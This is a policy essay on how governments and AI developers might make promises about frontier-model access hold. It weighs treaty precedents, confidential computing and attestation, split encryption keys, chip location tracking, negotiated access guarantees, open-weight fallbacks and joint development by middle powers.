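Governments have sometimes written treaties that change who holds the equipment. INTELSAT, an international organisation that began in 1964, owned communications satellites on its members' behalf. Its permanent rules, which took effect in 1973, consisted of two linked agreements. Governments signed one, and the telephone companies or agencies they chose signed the other. Comsat, a private company created by Congress, signed the second agreement for the United States. Members invested in proportion to their use of the satellites. Votes on the board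 depended on investment, but no member could cast more than 40 per cent of them.

A similar pair of agreements would place obligations on both companies and governments, which would address the main weakness of the drafted promise. If the joint organisation also owned the data centre, no single government could claim it as its own.

INTELSAT was founded in more favourable circumstances than AI developers and governments face now. The United States had a large lead and began with about 61 per cent of the investment, but it wanted other countries to join because a telephone network is worth more when it reaches more people. A developer gains less from sharing ownership of a model that it can already sell abroad. Members could use INTELSAT's satellites without being able to copy them. The organisation also started before private companies had built a competing network, whereas AI developers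 and cloud companies have already spent hundreds of billions of dollars. Even so, the permanent agreements took nearly nine years, and the Soviet Union stayed out and backed its own system.

Nuclear cooperation offers a closer comparison, partly because it involves the same two countries. The UAE's embassy cites the 2009 US-UAE agreement on civilian nuclear energy as part of the country's record of protecting American technology. Under that agreement, the UAE agreed not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel, both of which can help a country make a bomb. It also accepted international inspections, and the United States can demand its material and equipment back if the UAE breaks certain terms. The AI framework of 2025 has no comparable clauses. Some would be hard to apply to AI, since inspectors can weigh uranium and a country can return it, but a country that returns model weights may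 still have copies.

The nuclear record also shows that a home government can go back on a supply promise. In 1963 the United States agreed to supply fuel for an Indian power station at Tarapur for thirty years. India tested a nuclear device in 1974, and in 1978 Congress passed a law that required inspections of all a customer's nuclear sites. India refused, American deliveries stopped, and France took over the supply in the early 1980s. An Australian ministry might find it harder than India did to replace a frontier model with one of the same quality.

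A host government can control a site without controlling what is on it. During the attempted coup in July 2016, Turkish authorities cut the electricity for about a week to Incirlik air base, where the United States is widely believed to keep nuclear weapons. The base switched to generators, and American forces kept custody of any weapons and their codes. A developer that keeps its own encryption keys has some of the same protection, but it is weaker because a model's weights have to be decrypted whenever the model is in use, whereas a bomb can stay locked for decades.

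### Would Washington and Beijing accept checks?

Chatham House, the British think tank, argues that neither the United States nor China will currently accept an enforceable agreement on AI. The United States has many of the largest AI companies and can regulate them itself, so it has no reason to accept limits from abroad. China can't accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential weights and training processes. Chatham House adds that companies make most of the important decisions, while governments often lack the computers, staff and legal powers to evaluate models themselves. Two governments could therefore sign an agreement and be unable to tell whether their own companies were keeping to it.

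McBride and Thierer (2025) argue in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties* that AI treaties would be harder to monitor than nuclear ones. In their view, inspectors can monitor nuclear treaties because the goal is clear and the necessary parts are scarce or hard to move. To monitor AI, inspectors would probably need deep access to models, data and code, which competing states are very unlikely to grant. McBride and Thierer also expect states to cheat when their security is at stake.

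Events in 2026 partly support Chatham House's argument. Its description of the United States as preferring to shield its industry from any regulation no longer fits, because the US government has switched off two models and asked to review others before release. But the government acted on its own authority, as one would expect from that argument, and the incident channel with China was still not operating in mid-November.

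Although a ban on copying is hard to verify, many useful promises can be checked without inspecting a model. If the United States promised its allies 90 days' notice before cutting off access, every customer would know at once whether it had kept its word.

Governments also accept intrusive checks when they want something badly enough. An Emirati company is letting American officials monitor its chips because it hopes to buy more of them. But the UAE is the dependent party and has no matching right to check on American companies, so this example is little evidence of what the United States would accept.

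Other members of Pax Silica have more to bargain with. CEPA points out that most of the founding signatories control chokepoints of their own, such as Japan's in chemicals and optics. Japan could offer to notify the United States before restricting those supplies if the United States agreed to notify Japan before restricting a model. Each country would have to give up the ability to cut the other off without warning, though neither would have to reveal its secrets.

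Chatham House expects serious cooperation only after a crisis, once doing nothing has become worse than working together. The June order was a minor crisis for the allies that lost access, but it did much less harm to the US government, whose agreement they would need.

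## What would make the promises harder to break?

In the earlier numerical example, the host government gained 9 by breaking its word, so good intentions at signing would not protect the developer for long. A remedy has to shrink that gain, increase what a party loses by breaking its promise, or make the other side more likely to find out. It may also help the parties test models, guard weights and halt dangerous systems together, or it may only help one party manage without the others, which makes that party harder to coerce but does little for anyone else's safety.

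### Encrypted weights and signed reports

Confidential computing protects weights while the chips are using them, which ordinary encryption can't do. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, describes it as a set of practices for protecting data while a computer processes it, inside a sealed-off part of the processor called a trusted execution environment. The Californian developer could use it to protect its weights in the Gulf data centre.

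1. The developer encrypts the weights in California, sends the file to the Gulf and keeps the key.
2. A machine in the Gulf starts in a protected mode. As it loads its software, the processor computes a fingerprint, a number that changes if anyone alters the code.
3. The processor signs a report containing the fingerprint, using a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The AI chips produce a signed report of their own.
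4. The developer's computer in California checks the signatures and compares the fingerprint with a list of approved software. This check from a distance is remote attestation.
5. If everything matches, the developer sends the key over an encrypted connection that ends inside the protected part of the machine.
6. The machine decrypts the weights there, out of reach of the cloud company's own software.

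*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system of this kind that covers several AI chips. It encrypts the connections between the main processor and the AI chips, and among the AI chips themselves, so it also protects users' questions and the model's answers. A frontier model needs protection across several chips because it doesn't fit on one. Woodward and Rogoyski note that Moonshot advises running Kimi K3 on 64 or more chips.

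Confidential computing mainly reduces what the host can gain by breaking its promises, because even a technician with an administrator's login could not read the weights. The Australian ministry would benefit too, because an American cloud company could not read the ministry's questions and so could not hand them over.

If the fingerprint covered the weights and the filters, the signed report could also show the host government that the developer was running the version its testers had approved, without revealing the weights. This would help safety cooperation, since inspectors otherwise need access to the software to check this. But a fingerprint only identifies a program. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to a similar technology from the chipmaker AMD, points out that attestation proves what code the machine loaded, not that the code is correct. Someone both sides trust would have to examine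 the software first, and again after every update.

### What physical possession changes

The guarantee depends on who has the machine. According to *AMD SEV-SNP*, users of AMD's system don't have to trust the cloud company's software, but they do have to trust whoever physically holds the hardware not to attack it. Researchers have demonstrated practical physical attacks on current designs. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that chipmakers design these protections to stop hostile software, and have tended to sacrifice resistance to physical attacks to keep the machines fast. The security of a machine's surroundings therefore has to be assessed separately.

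The worst case is a host government that has turned against the developer, because it can enter the building, keep a machine for as long as it likes and hire specialists to work on it. Confidential computing protects the weights much better against a court order or a dishonest administrator than against a state laboratory with plenty of time.

The developer could add seals, cameras and guards from both countries. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) argues that hardware used to check on states should aim to make tampering evident, as nuclear inspectors do, because no hardware is tamper-proof. Seals make the host more likely to be caught, but they can't make the weights secret again. They protect the weights only if the host fears the consequences of being caught or the developer withholds the key in time.

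Ansari also rated 20 hardware mechanisms for readiness, using published research. Cloud companies' billing records and rough monitoring of electricity are available now. Software that distinguishes AI training from other work has reached 95 per cent accuracy when operators cooperate, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work. Chips that reliably count their own calculations would take 18 months to four years to develop, by an estimate Ansari cites, and another four years to become widespread. The mechanisms a treaty would need most are generally the least mature.

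*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that protecting weights from the most capable states could take many years, and that the other party must be able to verify the protection. A developer can reasonably use confidential computing now to guard an older model abroad, but would be unwise to rely on it alone to protect its newest weights in a country whose government might later want them.

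### Splitting the key

So far, the developer has held the key alone, so it could cut off the ministry and the host government. Instead, several parties could each hold part of the key, using a method the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. Suppose the key is the number 7. A straight line that crosses the vertical axis at 7 and rises by 4 at each step passes through 11, 15 and 19. The developer gets the first of these points, the host government the second, and an institution in a third country the third. Any two of them can redraw the line and find the 7, but one can't, because a line through a single point could cross the axis anywhere. Real systems apply the same principle with very large numbers and modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock.

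If any two of the three parties can start the model, neither the developer nor the host can prevent a restart alone. An American order to the developer would not stop the model in the Gulf if the other two kept supplying their shares. Requiring all three would let any one of them prevent a restart, which makes a dangerous model easier to halt but also gives each party a chokepoint. As a compromise, any one party could pause the model for 14 days and two could extend the pause, although they would need trustworthy software to apply that rule.

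Splitting the key creates a new danger because two parties could decrypt the whole model by combining their shares on an ordinary computer. The shares should therefore be combined only inside a machine that has passed attestation, but that machine is still in somebody's building. A split key also can't stop a model that is already running, unless the machine has to obtain the key again at intervals.

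ICANN, which coordinates the internet's address system, already uses this technique. It has divided access to the backup of an important security key among seven people from different countries, and five of them are needed to restore it. But that backup is only for emergencies, whereas a model's key is needed all the time. There seems to be no public example of a developer sharing the key to a frontier model with a foreign government in this way. The US government could also forbid such an arrangement, since it would be partly meant to withstand American orders.

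### Tracking the chips

The US Congress is close to requiring a different technical check, which would verify where exported chips are. The *Chip Security Act* (2025), as Senator Tom Cotton introduced it, would require location verification on advanced AI chips before anyone exports them or moves them abroad. Licence holders would have to report credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to another user or had been tampered with.

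The bill doesn't specify a method. One proposal is to time how long a chip takes to answer a message from a server at a known location. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can't be more than 1,000 kilometres away. A smuggler could delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but couldn't make it seem closer.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee announced its approval of the Chip Security Act in March (*Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026). *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (The Korea Times, 2026) reported that the Senate had since added the Act to its version of the annual defence bill, but that the Trump administration had not endorsed it by 11 November. In early December, Eastland cited people familiar with the talks as saying that congressional leaders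 had agreed to include it in the final defence package (*US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). Congress still had to pass the package, so the Act was not yet law.

The details may also have changed. The original text gave the Commerce Department 180 days to impose the requirement, while the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) allowed a year. Eastland describes a version that would accept inventory monitoring as an alternative to location tracking. Without waiting for the law, Nvidia now says it will require specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to use software that can show American auditors where its processors are, although it belongs to an industry group that had called tracking untested and possibly infeasible.

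Location checks would make smugglers more likely to be caught. Gomes cites a network that American prosecutors broke up in 2025, which had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in about eight months. But the checks would do little for the developer in the example, because the chips would stay in the same place if the Gulf government seized the data centre.

Host governments could gain indirectly if better tracking allows larger and faster shipments to partners, as the bill's sponsors hope. But the original bill also requires the Commerce Department to study further mechanisms within a year, including ways to change how illicitly acquired chips work. If that study led to a remote off switch, the US government would have new leverage over every foreign data centre with American chips. Host governments would get no matching information about what the United States does with its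 own chips.

### Notice, criteria and exemptions

The Australian ministry cannot tell from any of these devices whether its service will continue. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that governments negotiate standing assurances, as they do for supplies of energy and weapons. The terms would include published criteria for restricting a model, consultation before any restriction, exemptions for allies and some remedy if the home government broke the terms.

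Requiring notice before access to a model is cut off reduces what a home government can gain by threatening a cutoff. A ministry with 90 days' warning can try other models and move its work, so it has less reason to accept Washington's terms. Emergencies would still need a faster procedure.

Published criteria make an abuse easier to recognise. They might allow a cut-off only if a model could carry out a specified kind of attack and no comparable model was already available. Customers could then compare a cut-off order with the criteria, which they could not do in June 2026. Developers would also know what fault to repair.

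Exemptions for defenders would improve safety the most. Woodward and Rogoyski want allied countries' cyber-security agencies, incident responders and operators of critical infrastructure to keep access to a model when other users lose it. If governments agreed in advance on who qualifies, defenders could keep looking for weaknesses while officials investigated the model. In Canberra, for example, security staff might keep access after the staff who draft letters had lost it.

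Such an exemption would also give the home government's allies less reason to complain about a cut-off, so officials might use the power more often. The exemption still seems worth having, because a country can recover from slow correspondence more easily than from a successful attack on its power grid, and the notice period could protect everyone else.

### Who could enforce an access guarantee?

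Woodward and Rogoyski call for enforceable guarantees but don't settle who would enforce them. American courts have the most direct power over American officials. But the Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions under it from the usual law for challenging federal agencies, which mostly limits challengers to claims that the government has violated the Constitution or exceeded its powers. For courts to enforce the promises, Congress would have to write the notice period and the criteria into law and give affected customers a right to sue. Judges might still defer to the government on national security.

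An international tribunal could award compensation if a treaty gave it that power. A ruling would probably take years, and the tribunal could not switch the service back on. A large enough award would still make the promise more expensive to break, but a government that valued its freedom of action might not agree to such a treaty.

Allies could also enforce a guarantee themselves. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest using strengths such as Taiwan's chipmaking and the Dutch company ASML's lithography machines as bargaining power. The Match Act, which is in the same American defence package as the Chip Security Act, could weaken that power too. It would further restrict the chipmaking tools that ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron can sell to China. American officials would first negotiate with the allies and then, Eastland reports, impose the controls on foreign companies directly. Washington would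 then also have a say over who receives ASML's machines, so the Netherlands could hardly threaten to withhold them.

Developers could help by lobbying. The Economist argues that a country gains some leverage by becoming a large customer, because American developers need its revenue and so have a reason to oppose restrictions that hurt it. Woodward and Rogoyski agree that growing foreign revenue makes withdrawal unattractive, but note that the June order went ahead anyway. The most reliable guarantee would probably combine an American law, which courts could apply quickly, with a credible response from allies if Congress repealed it.

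### What distrust cost in satellite navigation

The United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate until 2000, and could still deny the service in a crisis afterward. Woodward and Rogoyski write that the possibility of losing access was enough to drive others to build alternatives. Europe funded Galileo despite decades of alliance with Washington, Russia revived GLONASS, and China built BeiDou. Together, the three systems cost tens of billions of dollars.

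Some of that money was well spent, because phones can now combine signals from several systems, which makes them more accurate and gives users a backup. But Europe might not have needed the satellites it paid for if it could have relied on an American promise.

The pressure to duplicate frontier AI may be stronger than it was for satellite navigation, because the United States has already cut off allied users once and a promise would have to bind private companies as well as a government. Duplication would also be more expensive. A navigation system needs maintenance and replacement satellites, but a frontier developer has to train ever larger models to stay competitive. Unlike a second navigation signal, each new frontier developer also adds danger, since it has weights that someone could steal and may feel pressure to release models before testing them properly.

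### Running models at home

Independence is much cheaper if a country only wants to run models. Woodward and Rogoyski propose a layered strategy that starts with negotiated access and adds domestic computers to run models, open-weight fallbacks, regional pooling, training for specialists and ordinary cyber-security. They give rough costs for the parts that a state without a frontier developer could afford, and contrast them with the cost of training a model.

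| What the country pays for | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| Domestic computers to run models for government and critical infrastructure | Tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars |
| Adapting an open-weight model to a national language or a particular field | Less than $10 million per model |
| Specialists to test, adapt and operate models | Tens of millions of dollars a year |
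| A cluster of 100,000 chips for training frontier models | $3 billion to $5 billion |
| Training one frontier model in late 2027 | $1 billion to $3 billion |

The cluster figure implies that each chip costs $30,000 to $50,000, so the 64 chips that Moonshot recommends for Kimi K3 would cost about $2 million to $3 million. Most governments could afford one installation, but the cost rises with the number of users.

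Britain has largely followed this approach. Its Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, while a cluster for training frontier models needs 25 to 35 times as much. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that Britain is paying for testing, talent and the capacity to run models domestically, rather than trying to match the leading developers.

They also advise organisations to use at least two independent suppliers, preferably in different producer states, to store an open-weight model locally in case both fail, and to have staff practise switching to it. A US presidential memorandum of June 2026 similarly directs national-security agencies to use models from diverse suppliers and to keep operational control of their systems.

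Domestic computers reduce what a foreign government can gain from a cut-off, but they don't make anyone else's model safer. The money for testing specialists has wider benefits, because a country that can find flaws in a model is a more useful partner for the developer and can also judge whether its fallback is good enough. Ordinary security measures also have wider benefits. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend limiting what AI agents can log in to, separating parts of a network and keeping records that would reveal a runaway process. An Australian agency with such records might notice an intruding agent without waiting for a warning from its developer.

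### Open-weight fallbacks

Once a ministry has stored a copy of an open-weight model, no foreign government can switch it off, which is a stronger guarantee than any treaty could provide. The fallback can also be a capable general-purpose system, as Kimi K3 is, though Kimi K3 is weaker at some security work. In the British and American assessment, it never achieved arbitrary code execution, the most serious kind of break-in, in 41 tasks, while the most capable closed models did so in about 20 on average. A ministry that switched to Kimi K3 would probably draft letters nearly as well but find fewer of the weaknesses in its networks.

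The guarantee covers only the copy the ministry already has, and later versions may never be released. Abecassis and colleagues expect security agencies to oppose the release of weights as open models become more dangerous. They add that some licences restrict use. Meta's Llama licence, for instance, prohibited most military applications.

A customer's own government, or an ally, might also restrict the models. In July 2026 the United States was reportedly considering limits on Chinese open-weight models. An association of small technology companies wrote to officials on behalf of 179 founders and member companies, asking for safeguards that depend on a model's abilities, users and deployment. Two days later Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others argued in a joint statement that defenders need models as capable as those that attackers use. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, OpenAI and Anthropic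 were arguing the opposite in Washington that week. The idea was still under discussion in November, when Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) asked in *Where the Weight Lies* what a ban would look like and whether anyone could implement it.

A ban could close download sites and stop cloud companies from serving the models, but could not easily remove copies from private machines. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise governments to keep lawfully obtained weights and enough computers to run them.

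The same permanence is a safety problem, because nobody can recall the copies and users can strip out the safeguards. But Gomes argues that restricting open models may push people towards smuggled chips, foreign providers and unsupervised use, where officials can see less. He would move the safeguards into the hardware, for example with chips that record training runs or limit unapproved work. This might eventually give countries both independence and some oversight. For now, anyone can run the weights on existing chips, which lack these controls, and Ansari's timetable suggests that replacing them would take most of a decade.

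If a government keeps its fallback model in storage and runs it only in regular drills, the ministry gets most of the bargaining power a fallback provides without adding another lightly guarded system to daily work. The ministry could test its own filters during those drills. The fallback would still serve independence, but it need not make safety worse.

### Joint development by middle powers

Several countries could try to build a frontier model together. Abecassis and colleagues propose a partnership of "bridge powers", countries with considerable talent and computing capacity but too little to stay at the frontier alone. Members would share the costs and have guaranteed access to the result. No single member could easily cut off the others, because the partners would have different interests and would have to agree.

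The proposal draws on resources that already exist or are under construction. The European Union plans up to five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 AI chips each. Abecassis and colleagues calculate that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. That figure includes people who moved to the United States long ago, so it is a generous estimate of how many would join.

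The Economist thinks a state-backed attempt to catch up would be doomed. OpenAI and Anthropic have each raised well over $100 billion, and it thinks no effort that spends much less would be credible. It also doubts that governments are good at risky research, and cites Quaero, a rival to Google that the French and German governments announced in 2005 and few people now remember.

The two sides are partly counting different costs. Abecassis and colleagues project that the largest training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028 and the largest cluster $20.6 billion. Leading developers may need several of each and may also have to pay for failed experiments. The Economist's figure covers everything those companies do, including serving customers. A partnership could spend less than OpenAI, but it would need much more than the cost of a single model.

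The projection also depends on how fast costs grow. Abecassis and colleagues start from $480 million in 2025 and multiply by 2.4 each year, the average since 2016. Woodward and Rogoyski cite growth of 3.5 times a year since 2020, which would put the 2028 training run at about $21 billion. Scale is a problem even before then, because all five gigafactories together would have slightly fewer chips than xAI's Colossus 2 (about 550,000).

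Abecassis and colleagues reply that the partnership doesn't need to match this spending. DeepSeek and Mistral came fairly close to the frontier with less, and a partnership could focus on reliability, which banks and hospitals may value more than the highest test scores. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months, so a determined state can always build a model as good as last year's best. Such a model would be enough for much of the ministry's work, but perhaps not for defending its networks against attackers with newer models.

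The partnership's effect on safety would depend in large part on its founding agreement. Members could use it to require outside testing, prompt incident reports and a shared procedure for halting the model. Private developers have so far offered these mostly by choice. The partnership would also add another competitor to the AI race, and its members would have to trust whichever of them held the model's weights. They would still depend on the United States for advanced chips. Abecassis and colleagues assume that the supply will continue, but the US government could restrict it if it saw the partnership as a rival.
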